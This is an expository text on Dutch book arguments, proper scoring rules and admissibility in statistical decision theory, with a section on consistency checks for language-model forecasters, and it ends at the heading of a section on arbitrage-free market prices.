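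De Finetti's agent posts a price for a ticket on each of finitely many events. A ticket pays 1 if its event happens and nothing otherwise. A bookmaker then chooses which tickets to trade, how many (fractions included), and whether the agent buys or sells, and she must trade at her posted prices.

Suppose she posts 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. The bookmaker sells her one ticket on each. She pays 1.2 and gets back 1 whatever the weather, so she loses 0.2. If she had posted 0.4 for each, he would have bought both tickets from her for 0.8 and collected 1. Either set of bets is a *Dutch book*, which gives her a *sure loss*. Declining all the bets uniformly dominates accepting them.

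### De Finetti's theorem

An agent's prices are *coherent* if they agree with at least one probability distribution over the states. De Finetti's theorem says that her prices are coherent if and only if no finite set of bets at those prices brings her a sure loss.

The proof represents each state as a point, called a truth vector, with a coordinate of 1 for every event that happens in that state and 0 for every event that does not. For the events rain and no rain, the truth vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let C be the set of all weighted averages of truth vectors, and let p be the list of posted prices. The prices are coherent exactly when p lies in C, because the weights in the average are then probabilities of the states. Predd, Osherson and colleagues prove this step in detail in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) and credit it to de Finetti.

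Let bᵢ be the number of tickets the agent buys on event i, counting tickets she sells as negative. She pays b·p and receives b·v if the truth vector is v, so her net gain is b·(v − p).

If p is in C, then some weights on the states make the average truth vector equal to p. Her average net gain under those weights is zero, so she cannot lose in every state.

Now suppose p is outside C. Because C is closed, bounded and convex, a hyperplane strictly separates it from p. This hyperplane has a normal vector b with b·p > b·v for every v in C, so an agent who trades the quantities in b pays more than she receives in every state. These quantities are the bookmaker's order. In the weather example, C is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the point (0.6, 0.6) lies above it. The normal vector is (1, 1), so the bookmaker sells her one ticket of each kind.

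The normal vector gave the prior in the proof of the complete class theorem, but here it gives bets on which the agent loses in every state. A prior exists only when there are no such bets. The number of states does not matter, because finitely many events have finitely many truth vectors, but infinitely many bets need separate treatment.

The theorem does not rule out a weaker fault. Suppose the agent prices a ticket on rain at 0 and a ticket on no rain at 1, although rain is possible. These prices agree with a probability distribution, so she is safe from a sure loss. But the bookmaker can take a ticket on rain from her for nothing, and she then loses 1 if it rains and gains nothing if it stays dry. Declining this bet dominates accepting it, though not uniformly.

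With finitely many states, her prices agree with a distribution that gives every state positive probability if and only if they rule out every set of bets on which she might lose and cannot win. De Finetti required only that she avoid a sure loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* that he chose this weaker requirement because it permits some distributions over infinitely many states that a stricter one would exclude.

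### Separate prices for buying and selling

De Finetti's agent has one price for each ticket and will either buy or sell at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes this as the assumption that someone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price must be happy to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned the assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a large theory without it in 1991.

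Suppose an agent will buy a ticket on rain for 0.3 or less, sell one for 0.6 or more, and do neither at prices in between. A careful person who had seen no weather forecast might behave this way. The condition for avoiding a sure loss is that at least one coherent list of prices lies between her buying and selling prices for every ticket (restated in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy 2026).

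The earlier proof still works if we replace the point p with the box of all price lists that lie between her buying and selling prices. If the box and C have no point in common, a hyperplane separates them, and its normal vector again gives the bets. Within the box, her total payment is lowest when every ticket she buys is at her buying price and every ticket she sells is at her selling price. She trades at these prices, and even then she pays more than she receives.

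Every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 is compatible with this agent's prices, so avoiding a sure loss gives her a set of distributions rather than a single one. Someone who buys tickets only at 0 and sells them only at 1 also avoids a sure loss, and her prices are compatible with every distribution. De Finetti gets a single distribution by requiring the agent to buy and sell at the same price.

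An agent's prices can also commit her to trades she hasn't noticed. Suppose the same agent will pay at most 0.2 for a ticket on no rain. She is already willing to sell a ticket on rain for 0.6, in which case she gains 0.6 if it stays dry and loses 0.4 if it rains. Buying a ticket on no rain for 0.4 has the same payoffs, so her limit of 0.2 is too low. In Walley's *natural extension*, the implied prices are the lowest and highest values allowed by the distributions compatible with her prices. For no rain, these are 0.4 and 0.7.

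### Conditional bets and new evidence

The bookmaker can also offer a conditional ticket, which he cancels and refunds if some condition fails. Suppose the agent posts prices of 0.5 for a weather front arriving, 0.3 for a front with rain, and 0.7 for rain conditional on a front arriving. She buys the conditional ticket for 0.7, buys 0.7 of a ticket on the front for 0.35, and sells a ticket on a front with rain for 0.3.

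| What happens | Conditional ticket | Front | Front with rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No front | 0 | −0.35 | +0.3 | −0.05 |
| Front with rain | +0.3 | +0.35 | −0.7 | −0.05 |
| Front without rain | −0.7 | +0.35 | +0.3 | −0.05 |

She avoids this loss only if her conditional price is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the ratio that defines a conditional probability. Schervish and colleagues point out that if her price for the front were zero, coherence would not restrict the conditional price. For the same reason, an agent certain of state 1 could plan anything for a warning light she did not expect to see.

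These prices all apply before anyone knows about the front. Testing what she should charge for rain afterwards requires a bookmaker who trades at two different times. In an example from Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), an agent prices some evidence at 0.2 and a claim, conditional on that evidence, at 0.50. She plans to raise her price for the claim to 0.60 if the evidence arrives. The bookmaker sells her a ticket for $0.02 that pays $0.10 if the evidence arrives, and buys from her a $1 conditional ticket on the claim for $0.50. If the evidence never arrives, she loses $0.02. If it does, she gains $0.08 on the first ticket but then pays $0.60 for a ticket like the one she sold for $0.50, so she again loses $0.02.

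She avoids this loss by keeping the price at 0.50, as Bayes' theorem requires. But the bookmaker had to know her plan to choose his early bets. If she were going to lower her price, he would have had to sell her the conditional ticket instead of buying it. If she changes her mind in ways nobody can foresee, no set of bets guarantees him a win. The argument therefore gives her a reason not to plan to depart from Bayes' theorem, which is weaker than a duty to follow it when the time comes. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, adds that the theorems behind such arguments need substantial assumptions about which evidence the agent might receive.

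### What a sure loss proves

People do not usually post prices for everything they have an opinion about. A woman who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain can avoid a sure loss without changing her opinions by refusing the second ticket or refusing to bet at all. The argument applies literally to those who do quote prices, such as insurers and bookmakers. For others, a defender of the argument has to ask what prices they would quote if they had to, a kind of hypothetical choice that Demski and Manski wanted to avoid.

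A deeper objection is that someone willing to buy each ticket separately may not be willing to buy them together. Suppose someone enjoys a small gamble. She would pay 0.6 for a ticket on rain, partly for the excitement, and also 0.6 for a ticket on no rain. Together the two tickets involve no gamble, so she would pay only 1 for the pair. Once she has bought one, she will pay at most 0.4 for the other, so the bookmaker cannot sell her both for 1.2. Her two separate prices break the laws of probability even though she has made no mistake about the weather.

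De Finetti's set-up rules her out by assumption, because his agent must trade each ticket at its posted price whatever else she holds. Dominance forced the earlier agent with two menus to use the same weights for both only if the payoffs from the two were added together, and the betting argument relies on the same condition. The condition is reasonable when the stakes are small and the agent cares only about money, but it does not follow from a wish to avoid losses.

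Some philosophers answer that the bookmaker only illustrates an inconsistency the agent already has. David Christensen develops this reading in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" is plainly irrational, and it seems she is irrational in much the same way if she is more confident of P than of "P or Q". On this reading, an agent with prices of 0.6 and 0.6 values the same pair of tickets at 1.2 when she adds up her prices and at 1 when she looks at what the pair pays.

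This removes the worry about refusing to bet, since an inconsistency exists whether or not anyone exploits it, but the worry about packages remains. The woman who likes small gambles has never valued the pair at 1.2, so to show that she is inconsistent we would have to show that she ought to value it at the sum of her prices. A defender can stipulate that a degree of belief corresponds to the fair price for someone with no taste for gambling and no need to hedge. This is sensible, but much of the conclusion then depends on that stipulation.

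### Replacing the bookmaker with a score

De Finetti also gave an argument that does not involve a bookmaker, in which the agent's forecasts are scored for accuracy. Her *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between her forecasts and the truth, which is 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose she makes the incoherent forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. Whether or not it rains, she is off by 0.4 on one and 0.6 on the other, so her penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If she had forecast 0.5 for each, her penalty would have been lower in both states, at 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

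The proof uses the same picture as before. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast f to the truth vector v. If f lies outside C, let g be the point of C closest to it. The line from f to g meets C at a right angle or an obtuse one, so for every truth vector,

‖v − f‖² ≥ ‖v − g‖² + ‖g − f‖².

Moving from f to g therefore reduces the penalty in every state by at least the squared distance between them. In the example, g is (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty falls by exactly the squared distance, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The direction from g to f is (1, 1), which is also the bookmaker's order.

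De Finetti proved that the same forecasts pass both tests. Schervish and colleagues report that he later recognised a practical advantage of the score, which is that it gives the agent an incentive to be honest. If she posts prices and expects the bookmaker to buy, she does better to set them above what she thinks the tickets are worth. Under the Brier score, she does best to report what she believes, as in the earlier forecasting problem.

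A score with this property is *strictly proper*. Predd and colleagues show that the result holds for every continuous, strictly proper score, when the penalties for finitely many events are added up:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every state.
- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every state.

No coherent forecast is dominated. A coherent forecast agrees with some distribution, and under that distribution its expected penalty is lower than any other forecast's. A uniquely optimal choice is undominated, whether or not the prior has full support.

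For incoherent forecasts, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a measure suited to each score. Let s(1, x) and s(0, x) be the penalties for forecasting x when the event does and does not happen, and define φ(x) = −x s(1, x) − (1 − x) s(0, x). This is the expected penalty of an honest forecaster who believes x, with its sign reversed. It is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. The *Bregman divergence* from f to v adds up, over the events, the height of φ at vᵢ above its tangent at fᵢ:

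d(v, f) = Σᵢ [φ(vᵢ) − φ(fᵢ) − φ′(fᵢ)(vᵢ − fᵢ)].

For the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x and d is the squared distance. In general, the penalty equals d(v, f) plus an amount the forecaster cannot affect. If g is the point of C with the smallest d(g, f), then d(v, g) ≤ d(v, f) − d(g, f) for every v in C, so g has a lower penalty than f in every state. A separate argument covers scores like the logarithmic one, where the penalty for a confident error can be infinite.

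In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce based a defence of probability on an argument of this kind. On his view, a believer should want her degrees of belief to be close to the truth, whatever she plans to do with them. If they are incoherent, she can see without any evidence that other degrees of belief would be closer. His argument does not rely on bets or money.

### What the accuracy argument assumes

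The argument depends on how we measure closeness to the truth. Suppose the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square. For someone 60% sure of rain, Predd and colleagues calculate an expected penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.60 and 0.47 if she reports 0.65, so this score is not proper. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) then gets a penalty of 1 in both states. No other forecast gets a smaller penalty in both, because any forecast's penalties in the two states add up to 2.

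The problem is worse with three runners, exactly one of whom will win. A forecast of 1/3 for each receives a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whoever wins. Forecasting 0 for each, which is incoherent, receives a penalty of only 1. Anyone who thinks plain differences are the right measure should therefore prefer the incoherent forecast here. We can reject the measure because it rewards dishonest reports. But someone who doubts that beliefs should be probabilities may reasonably ask why honesty should mean minimising an *expected* penalty, since calculating an expectation requires probabilities.

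The recommended correction varies even among strictly proper scores. The Brier score moves the forecast (0.9, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), while the logarithmic score moves it to about (0.82, 0.18). The logarithmic correction does not dominate the original forecast under the Brier score, because its penalty on a dry day is 1.35 and the original's is 1.30.

A dominating forecast is not always the best one to adopt. The only coherent forecasts that dominate (0.6, 0.6) under the Brier score give rain a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51. If the agent has good evidence that the chance of rain is 60%, she should instead lower her probability of no rain and forecast (0.6, 0.4). Her Brier score is then 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it does not, compared with 0.52 in both cases before, so the new forecast does not dominate the old one. As with inadmissible rules in general, knowing that her forecast is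 dominated does not tell her which forecast should replace it.

The theorem covers only finitely many events. If honest reporting is just one of several ways to minimise the expected penalty, a coherent forecast may tie with an incoherent one instead of beating it. Predd and colleagues left open what happens with discontinuous scores. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) reports that the two tests still agree for conditional events under bounded scores.

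### Language models as forecasters

Language models now answer thousands of forecasting questions, usually one at a time, which does nothing to make the answers consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses de Finetti's idea to test whether their forecasts are consistent. One appeal of the test is that it gives a result immediately, even for questions about 2028.

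The original questions came from two forecasting websites or were generated from news articles. A language model then wrote related questions, such as the negation of the original, and a separate model call checked the logic. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups of related questions, 500 for each of ten logical checks.

To measure a violation, Paleka and colleagues treat the answers as the prices of an automatic market maker. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives ln p′ − ln p if it happens, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. The violation is the largest profit he can guarantee himself. For an event and its negation, with forecasts a and b, it is

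−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 give the trader a profit of about 0.041. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) would cut the forecaster's logarithmic penalty by the same amount in either state, so here the trader's profit equals the forecaster's loss of accuracy. A group of answers fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly the profit from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

The table gives failure rates for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

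| Relation between the forecasts | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more likely than one it implies | 27% | 18% |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, larger violations went with worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the check on conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 and 0.71. For negation, it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, so relying on a single check can mislead. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time, and they warn that stronger models may simply be better at both forecasting and avoiding violations.

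They also tried replacing a model's answers with the trader's corrected prices. This made the answers more consistent on the check used for the correction, but did not reliably help on other checks or improve accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the checks to an eight-billion-parameter model before and after training it for accuracy. Violations fell by 15% overall, but violations of the negation check rose by 46%.

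Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including some of the year's strongest. They divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of all 14 events that can be built from them. They then computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. By the separation argument, this profit equals the smallest margin within which a coherent set of forecasts can match the model's on every event. For example, forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its complement would score 0.1.

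The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions together. When asked one question at a time, it became less coherent if the request mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Random variation can't explain much of its incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in five repetitions. Andrews and Sarkar caution that such answers may not correspond to anything the model believes, and it is hard to treat them as a settled prior when an irrelevant remark changes them.

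If incoherent forecasts are dominated, correcting them should improve accuracy, and it does, but less than one might hope. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each item in a forecasting benchmark and had a system based on GPT-5.1 forecast all of them. Adjusting the forecasts to make them fully consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A small model trained to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one improved the score by 9.3%, though some inconsistencies remained. Another language model, asked to reconcile the forecasts without being trained to do so, made them fully consistent but 4% worse than the originals.

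This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty over all the related questions, whereas Yuan and colleagues scored only the original ones. When (0.6, 0.6) becomes (0.5, 0.5) and it rains, the penalty on "no rain" falls from 0.36 to 0.25, but the penalty on "rain" rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so someone who only wanted to know about rain is worse off.

A model can also become coherent by giving uninformative answers. If it answers 50% to every question, it passes the negation and paraphrase checks. When Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that bets on their inconsistencies, violations involving negation fell about a hundredfold, but half the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a training term that rewarded calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, prevented this.

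A forecaster can also be calibrated without being coherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the example of a forecaster who always knows whether an event will happen and says 0 or 1 accordingly, but answers 1/2 when asked about its negation. If the event happens half the time, each kind of answer matches the frequencies perfectly. Yet every pair of answers adds up to 1/2 or 3/2, so a bookmaker who sees both can take half a unit from her each time.

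## Infinitely many states

The proof of the finite theorem separates two convex sets in a space with one dimension for each state. Many ordinary problems have infinitely many states, such as estimating a quantity that could be any real number. An admissible rule may then be optimal for no prior, and a rule that seems to come from a prior may be dominated. Several theorems restore a link between admissibility and priors, but most of them either replace optimal rules with limits of such rules or change what counts as a prior. They use risk, or expected loss, so lower numbers are better.

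### Estimating a normal mean

Suppose θ could be any real number, and the agent sees one measurement x, which is normally distributed around θ with variance 1. She must estimate θ and loses the square of her error.

The obvious estimate is x itself, and its risk is 1 whatever θ is. She could instead shrink the measurement towards zero by reporting cx, with c between 0 and 1. The risk is then c² + (1 − c)²θ², which is below 1 when θ is near zero and above 1 when θ is far from it.

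If her prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the average risk of cx is c² + (1 − c)²v. This is lowest at c = v/(v + 1), where it also equals v/(v + 1). No other kind of rule does better, because vx/(v + 1) is the mean of her updated distribution, and the mean minimises expected squared error. With v = 9, for example, she should report 0.9x, which has an average risk of 0.9. As v grows, the best rule approaches x but never equals it.

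No other prior makes x optimal either. Let m(x) be the probability density of the measurement, averaged over the prior. Differentiating m shows that the updated mean is x + m′(x)/m(x). If this equaled x everywhere, m would be constant, but a constant density on an infinite line cannot integrate to one.

Yet x is admissible. Suppose another rule had a risk of at most 1 everywhere and less than 1 somewhere. Risk varies continuously with θ in this problem, so the rule would beat x by at least a fixed amount throughout some interval. Under a normal prior with a large variance v, that interval has a probability roughly proportional to 1/√v, so the rule would beat x on average by at least a fixed multiple of 1/√v. But the best rule for that prior beats x on average by only 1 − v/(v + 1) = 1/(v + 1), which is smaller once v is large enough. So no such rule exists. Statisticians call this technique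 Blyth's method.

### Ten means at once

Now suppose the agent estimates ten unrelated quantities from one measurement of each, and her loss is the sum of the ten squared errors. Reporting the measurements has a risk of 10 in every state. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that this rule is inadmissible whenever there are three or more quantities, even though reporting x is admissible for each quantity alone.

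In 1961, Willard James and Stein published a rule that does better. With d quantities, it multiplies every measurement by 1 − (d − 2)/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. Random error makes ‖x‖² too large, by d on average, so some shrinking should help.

To find its risk, write the rule as x − g(x), with g(x) = (d − 2)x/‖x‖². The risk is then

d − 2E[(x − θ)·g(x)] + E‖g(x)‖².

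Integrating by parts shows that E[(x − θ)·g(x)] is the average of the sum of the derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂xᵢ, which works out as (d − 2)²/‖x‖². Since ‖g(x)‖² is also (d − 2)²/‖x‖², the risk is

d − (d − 2)² E[1/‖x‖²].

This risk is below d in every state. If all ten quantities are zero, the average of 1/‖x‖² is 1/8, so the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. It is about 6.2 if each quantity is 1, and about 9.94 if each is 10.

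The rule reduces the total expected error, but if one quantity is large and the others are near zero, its estimate of the large one can be worse than that quantity's measurement alone. Someone who cares only about that quantity therefore has no reason to use the rule.

Blyth's method fails in ten dimensions because a widely spread prior gives even a large region little probability. Under a normal prior with variance v in each direction, a fixed ball has probability roughly proportional to v^(−d/2), while the best rule's average loss is d/(v + 1) lower than that of the measurements. From three dimensions upwards, the ball's probability shrinks faster than this difference as v grows, so a rule can do better than the measurements throughout the ball without contradiction.

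### Flat priors

An agent who knows nothing about θ might want to give equal weight to all intervals of equal length. The total weight is then infinite, so this flat prior is not a probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior *improper* but often use it in Bayes' theorem, since the infinite total may cancel when they divide.

In the normal problem, the flat prior gives a normal posterior distribution centered at x, so the estimate is x. This estimate is admissible for one quantity but dominated for ten, even though the calculation is the same in both cases. The earlier proof that full-support priors yield admissible rules does not apply here, because it compares the average risks of two rules, and both averages are infinite under a flat prior.

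The measurements are at least not uniformly dominated, because the advantage of the James–Stein rule fades as the quantities grow. *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (Heath and Sudderth, 1978) shows that flat priors can do worse. In its example, θ is a positive number and x is equally likely to fall anywhere between θ/2 and 3θ/2. After seeing x, an agent with a flat prior gives the event θ ≤ x a probability of log(3/2)/log 3, or about 37%. But this event happens half the time, whatever θ is, so a gambler who always bets on it at her price gains about 0.13 per ticket on average in every state.

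The flat prior also leads her to a dominated estimate. Suppose her loss from estimating a is |θ − a|/a, capped at 3. The flat prior recommends 4x/3, which has a risk of about 0.284 in every state. Reporting 2x/√3, or about 1.15x, lowers the risk to about 0.268 in every state, so it uniformly dominates her rule.

The trouble comes from making the prior flat on the wrong scale. Since x is θ multiplied by a random factor, log x is log θ plus a random error, much as in the normal problem. If she makes the prior flat in log θ, she gives even odds that θ is at most x, and her best estimate is exactly 2x/√3.

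### Limits of optimal rules

One way to repair the theorem is to allow limits. Wald proved the first theorem of this kind in 1949, and Lucien Le Cam extended it in 1955. Duanmu and Roy give a modern version due to Lawrence Brown, by which every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules for almost every observation. Each of the priors needs to cover only finitely many states. The theorem has these conditions:

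- The observations have a density that is positive in every state.
- The actions form a closed convex set in a finite-dimensional space.
- In each state, the loss is a strictly convex function of the action, and it grows without limit as the action moves off to infinity.
- The loss from an action is never higher than the limit of the losses from actions that approach it.

The normal problem meets all of these conditions, and x is the limit of the rules vx/(v + 1) as v grows. But the ten measurements are also a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, and they are dominated, so being a limit does not guarantee that a rule is admissible. Kudo's *Bayes Class and Wald Class* mentions an example by T. Kusama in which every rule is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, so the criterion excludes nothing.

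Wald also studied *extended Bayes* rules. A rule is extended Bayes if, for every positive ε, there is a prior under which its average risk is within ε of the lowest possible. The ten measurements qualify, since their average risk exceeds the minimum by only 10/(v + 1), which shrinks toward zero as v grows. Wald proved that for every rule, some extended Bayes rule does at least as well in every state, provided the set of rules is compact in a sense under which a limit of rules never has a higher risk than the limit of their risks.

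Duanmu and Roy prove that ordinary priors are enough if the states form a compact Hausdorff space (Hausdorff means that any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods) and every rule's risk is continuous. Under these conditions, a rule is Bayes-optimal for some ordinary prior exactly when no rule uniformly dominates it. Both properties are relative to the non-random rules and finite mixtures of them. Wald had needed stronger conditions. The theorem applies to the normal problem if θ must lie between −5 and 5, with the endpoints included. Using the measurement x as the estimate of θ is then no longer a counterexample, because replacing any estimate outside that range with the nearest endpoint lowers the risk in every state by at least some fixed positive amount.

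Excluding a single endpoint from the set of states can break the link between being admissible and being optimal under some prior. In a simplified version of one of Duanmu and Roy's examples, a coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads, which may be any number above 0 and up to 1. The agent sees one toss and estimates θ under squared error. Always answering 0, even after heads, is admissible. A rule that gives a positive answer after tails does worse when θ is close enough to 0. A rule that answers 0 after tails and b > 0 after heads does worse when θ is below b/2. But no prior makes always answering 0 optimal, because the optimal answer is an average of possible values of θ, which are all above 0. If θ could also be 0, a prior certain that θ = 0 would make always answering 0 optimal.

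### Priors that add up only over finitely many events

An ordinary probability distribution is *countably additive*. If no two events in an infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A *finitely additive* distribution only has to satisfy this for finite collections of events. It can describe a fair lottery over all the positive integers, in which each number has probability 0, the even numbers have probability 1/2, and some number is certain to win.

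De Finetti thought people should be free to hold such opinions. According to *Beyond Finite Additivity*, he argued that if a uniform distribution is allowed over finitely many cases and over a bounded interval, it should be allowed over infinitely many cases too. Countable additivity forbids that distribution and forces the agent to put nearly all her probability on finitely many numbers. He found it strange that a purely formal axiom should do this.

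Using these priors, Heath and Sudderth connect sure loss in betting with uniform dominance. Their first theorem concerns a game that David Freedman and Roger Purves had analysed in 1969 for finitely many states and observations. A master of ceremonies chooses a state and draws an observation x from that state's distribution. A bookmaker and a gambler both see x, and the bookmaker posts prices for tickets on sets of states. The gambler bets, and then the master of ceremonies reveals the state.

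The gambler may combine finitely many betting systems. Each one specifies, for every x, which set of states to bet on and how many tickets to buy or sell, up to some limit. His expected profit in a state is an average over the observations that might occur in that state, so he can lose on particular occasions. The bookmaker's prices are coherent if no combination gives the gambler an expected profit of at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Heath and Sudderth's two theorems are as follows:

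- The prices are coherent if and only if there is a finitely additive prior under which every betting system has an average profit of zero. If the prices after each observation form a probability distribution, this means that they are updated probabilities from that prior.
- A rule that is Bayes-optimal for a finitely additive prior is never uniformly dominated. If the loss is bounded and the agent can mix any available rules, every rule that is not uniformly dominated is Bayes-optimal for some finitely additive prior.

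When there are finitely many states, finitely additive priors are ordinary priors. The first theorem then extends de Finetti's theorem to prices posted after an observation, and the second repeats the earlier result that a decision is Bayes-optimal for some prior exactly when it is not uniformly dominated.

The proof is nearly identical in the two cases, and Heath and Sudderth (1976) had already set it out in a technical report of the same title. For the bets, the proof uses the functions that give a betting system's expected profit in each state. For the decision, it uses the functions that give how much the agent would gain in each state by switching to another rule. By assumption, no function in either family stays above a positive constant across all states, and neither does any weighted average of functions from the same family.

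Let G be the set of all bounded functions that are above some fixed positive amount everywhere. G is convex, and it has an interior because it contains every function close enough to the constant 1. The separation theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces requires such an interior, and it gives a way of averaging functions over the states. The average of a function that is never negative is never negative, and no profit or gain in the family has a positive average. This way of averaging is a finitely additive prior, but the proof doesn't show that it is countably additive. In the decision problem, the agent's rule is optimal under this prior. In the betting problem, the gambler can also reverse each system, so the average profits must all be zero.

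In the normal problem, a suitable prior is one that stays the same when we shift all the values of θ by the same amount. It gives every bounded interval probability 0. Heath and Sudderth prove that it leads to the same updated distribution as the flat prior, and that x is Bayes-optimal for it even though squared error has no upper limit. The same is true of ten measurements, even though the James–Stein rule beats them in every state. Its advantage shrinks toward zero as the quantities get further from zero, and the prior gives probability 1 to their lying beyond any distance we name, so the average advantage is zero.

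Heath and Sudderth's condition that the loss be bounded excludes many standard estimation problems. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, require only that the loss be bounded below, and allow it to be infinite. If both the priors and the randomisations may be finitely additive, every such decision problem has a smallest complete class, a minimax rule and a least favourable prior, and every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal. When losses are unbounded, the probabilities of events don't determine every expected value, so a prior in this theorem also has to specify some expected values directly.

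Their two-state example shows why the randomisations must change too. An agent gives probabilities for an event and for its complement. Her loss is the Brier score plus 0.5 for each forecast on the wrong side of 1/2. If she reports 0.5 for both, her loss is 1 in either state. If she reports 0.51 and 0.49, her loss is about 0.48 when the event happens and 1.52 when it does not. As the first forecast falls towards 0.5, these losses approach 0.5 and 1.5, but she can never obtain that pair because her loss jumps at 0.5. Many of her rules are therefore dominated only by rules that are themselves dominated, so the admissible rules are not a complete class.

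A finitely additive chance device can fill the gap by picking a number that is certain to be above 0.5 but within any given distance of it. Nobody could build such a device, so the theorem covers every problem partly by giving the agent options she does not have. The finite theorem used a coin that she could toss.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and Roy keep the usual rules for calculating with probabilities but enlarge the number system. They use nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic that adds infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every positive real number) and infinitely large numbers. An agent can then have a normal prior whose variance v is infinitely large. Under this prior, the average risk of using the measurement x as the estimate exceeds the minimum by 1/(v + 1), which is infinitesimal.

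Their main theorem is that a rule with finite risk in every state is not uniformly dominated exactly when, for some prior of this kind, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. The rule is again compared with non-random rules and finite mixtures of them. The theorem requires no bound on the loss and no condition on the set of states. The proof uses a set that contains every ordinary state but behaves like a finite set in the enlarged system, so a version of the finite separation argument applies. A suitable prior for the agent who always answers 0 about the coin assigns probability 1 to a particular infinitesimal chance of heads.

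Duanmu and Roy also give a sufficient condition for admissibility when distances between states are defined and risks are continuous. A rule is admissible if some prior gives every ball of ordinary size around an ordinary state a probability infinitely larger than the rule's shortfall from the optimum under that prior. For a single normal mean and a prior of infinite variance v, an interval's probability is of order 1/√v and the shortfall is of order 1/v, so x is admissible. This is Blyth's argument with one infinite variance in place of a sequence of finite ones. Duanmu and Roy say the same prior works for two means, but a disc's probability and the shortfall are then both of order 1/v, so their condition fails. The two measurements are admissible, but proving this requires another prior.

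### Dominance with a fair lottery over the integers

Finitely additive priors protect an agent from uniform dominance, but some of them conflict with stronger principles. Suppose her prior is the fair lottery over the positive integers, and someone offers her a free ticket that pays 1/n if the number n wins. Whatever number we name, she is certain that the winning number will be larger, so she values the ticket at less than every positive amount, which means at zero. She is therefore indifferent between the ticket and nothing, although the ticket pays something in every state. Under a countably additive prior, a payoff that is positive in every state always has a positive average.

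If she accepts infinitely many bets at once, she can also lose a fixed amount. She thinks a ticket that pays 1 if a particular number wins is worth nothing, so she is willing to give one away for each number. Exactly one ticket will win, and she will have to pay 1. *Beyond Finite Additivity* describes a clear conflict between de Finetti's lottery and his test for sure loss. He avoids the conflict by applying the test only to finite sets of bets. Seidenfeld and Schervish point out in *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* that he and Savage both resisted requiring countable additivity.

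Learning causes a further problem. Suppose there are two such lotteries, and the agent thinks that neither result is evidence about the other. Whatever the first number is, learning it will make her certain that the second is larger, and vice versa. It seems reasonable that if she would prefer one bet to another whatever number she learned, she should prefer it now. But if she applies this principle to the first number, she should bet that the second is larger, and if she applies it to the second, she should bet the opposite. Duanmu and Roy describe such failures, known as *nonconglomerability*, as a drawback of leaving the standard Bayesian framework.

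One of these sets of updated odds would fail Heath and Sudderth's test. Let the second number be the state and the first the observation. After every observation, the agent prices "the second is larger" at 1. A gambler who always sells her that ticket expects to gain 1 in every state, because in each state the first number is certain to be larger. A single betting system can include all these sales, because a system covers infinitely many observations.

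An agent can avoid these problems by using only countably additive priors, but then some undominated rules are not optimal for any prior she can use. In the normal problem, she could never simply report her measurement, although no other rule dominates doing so.

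## Market prices that allow no arbitrage

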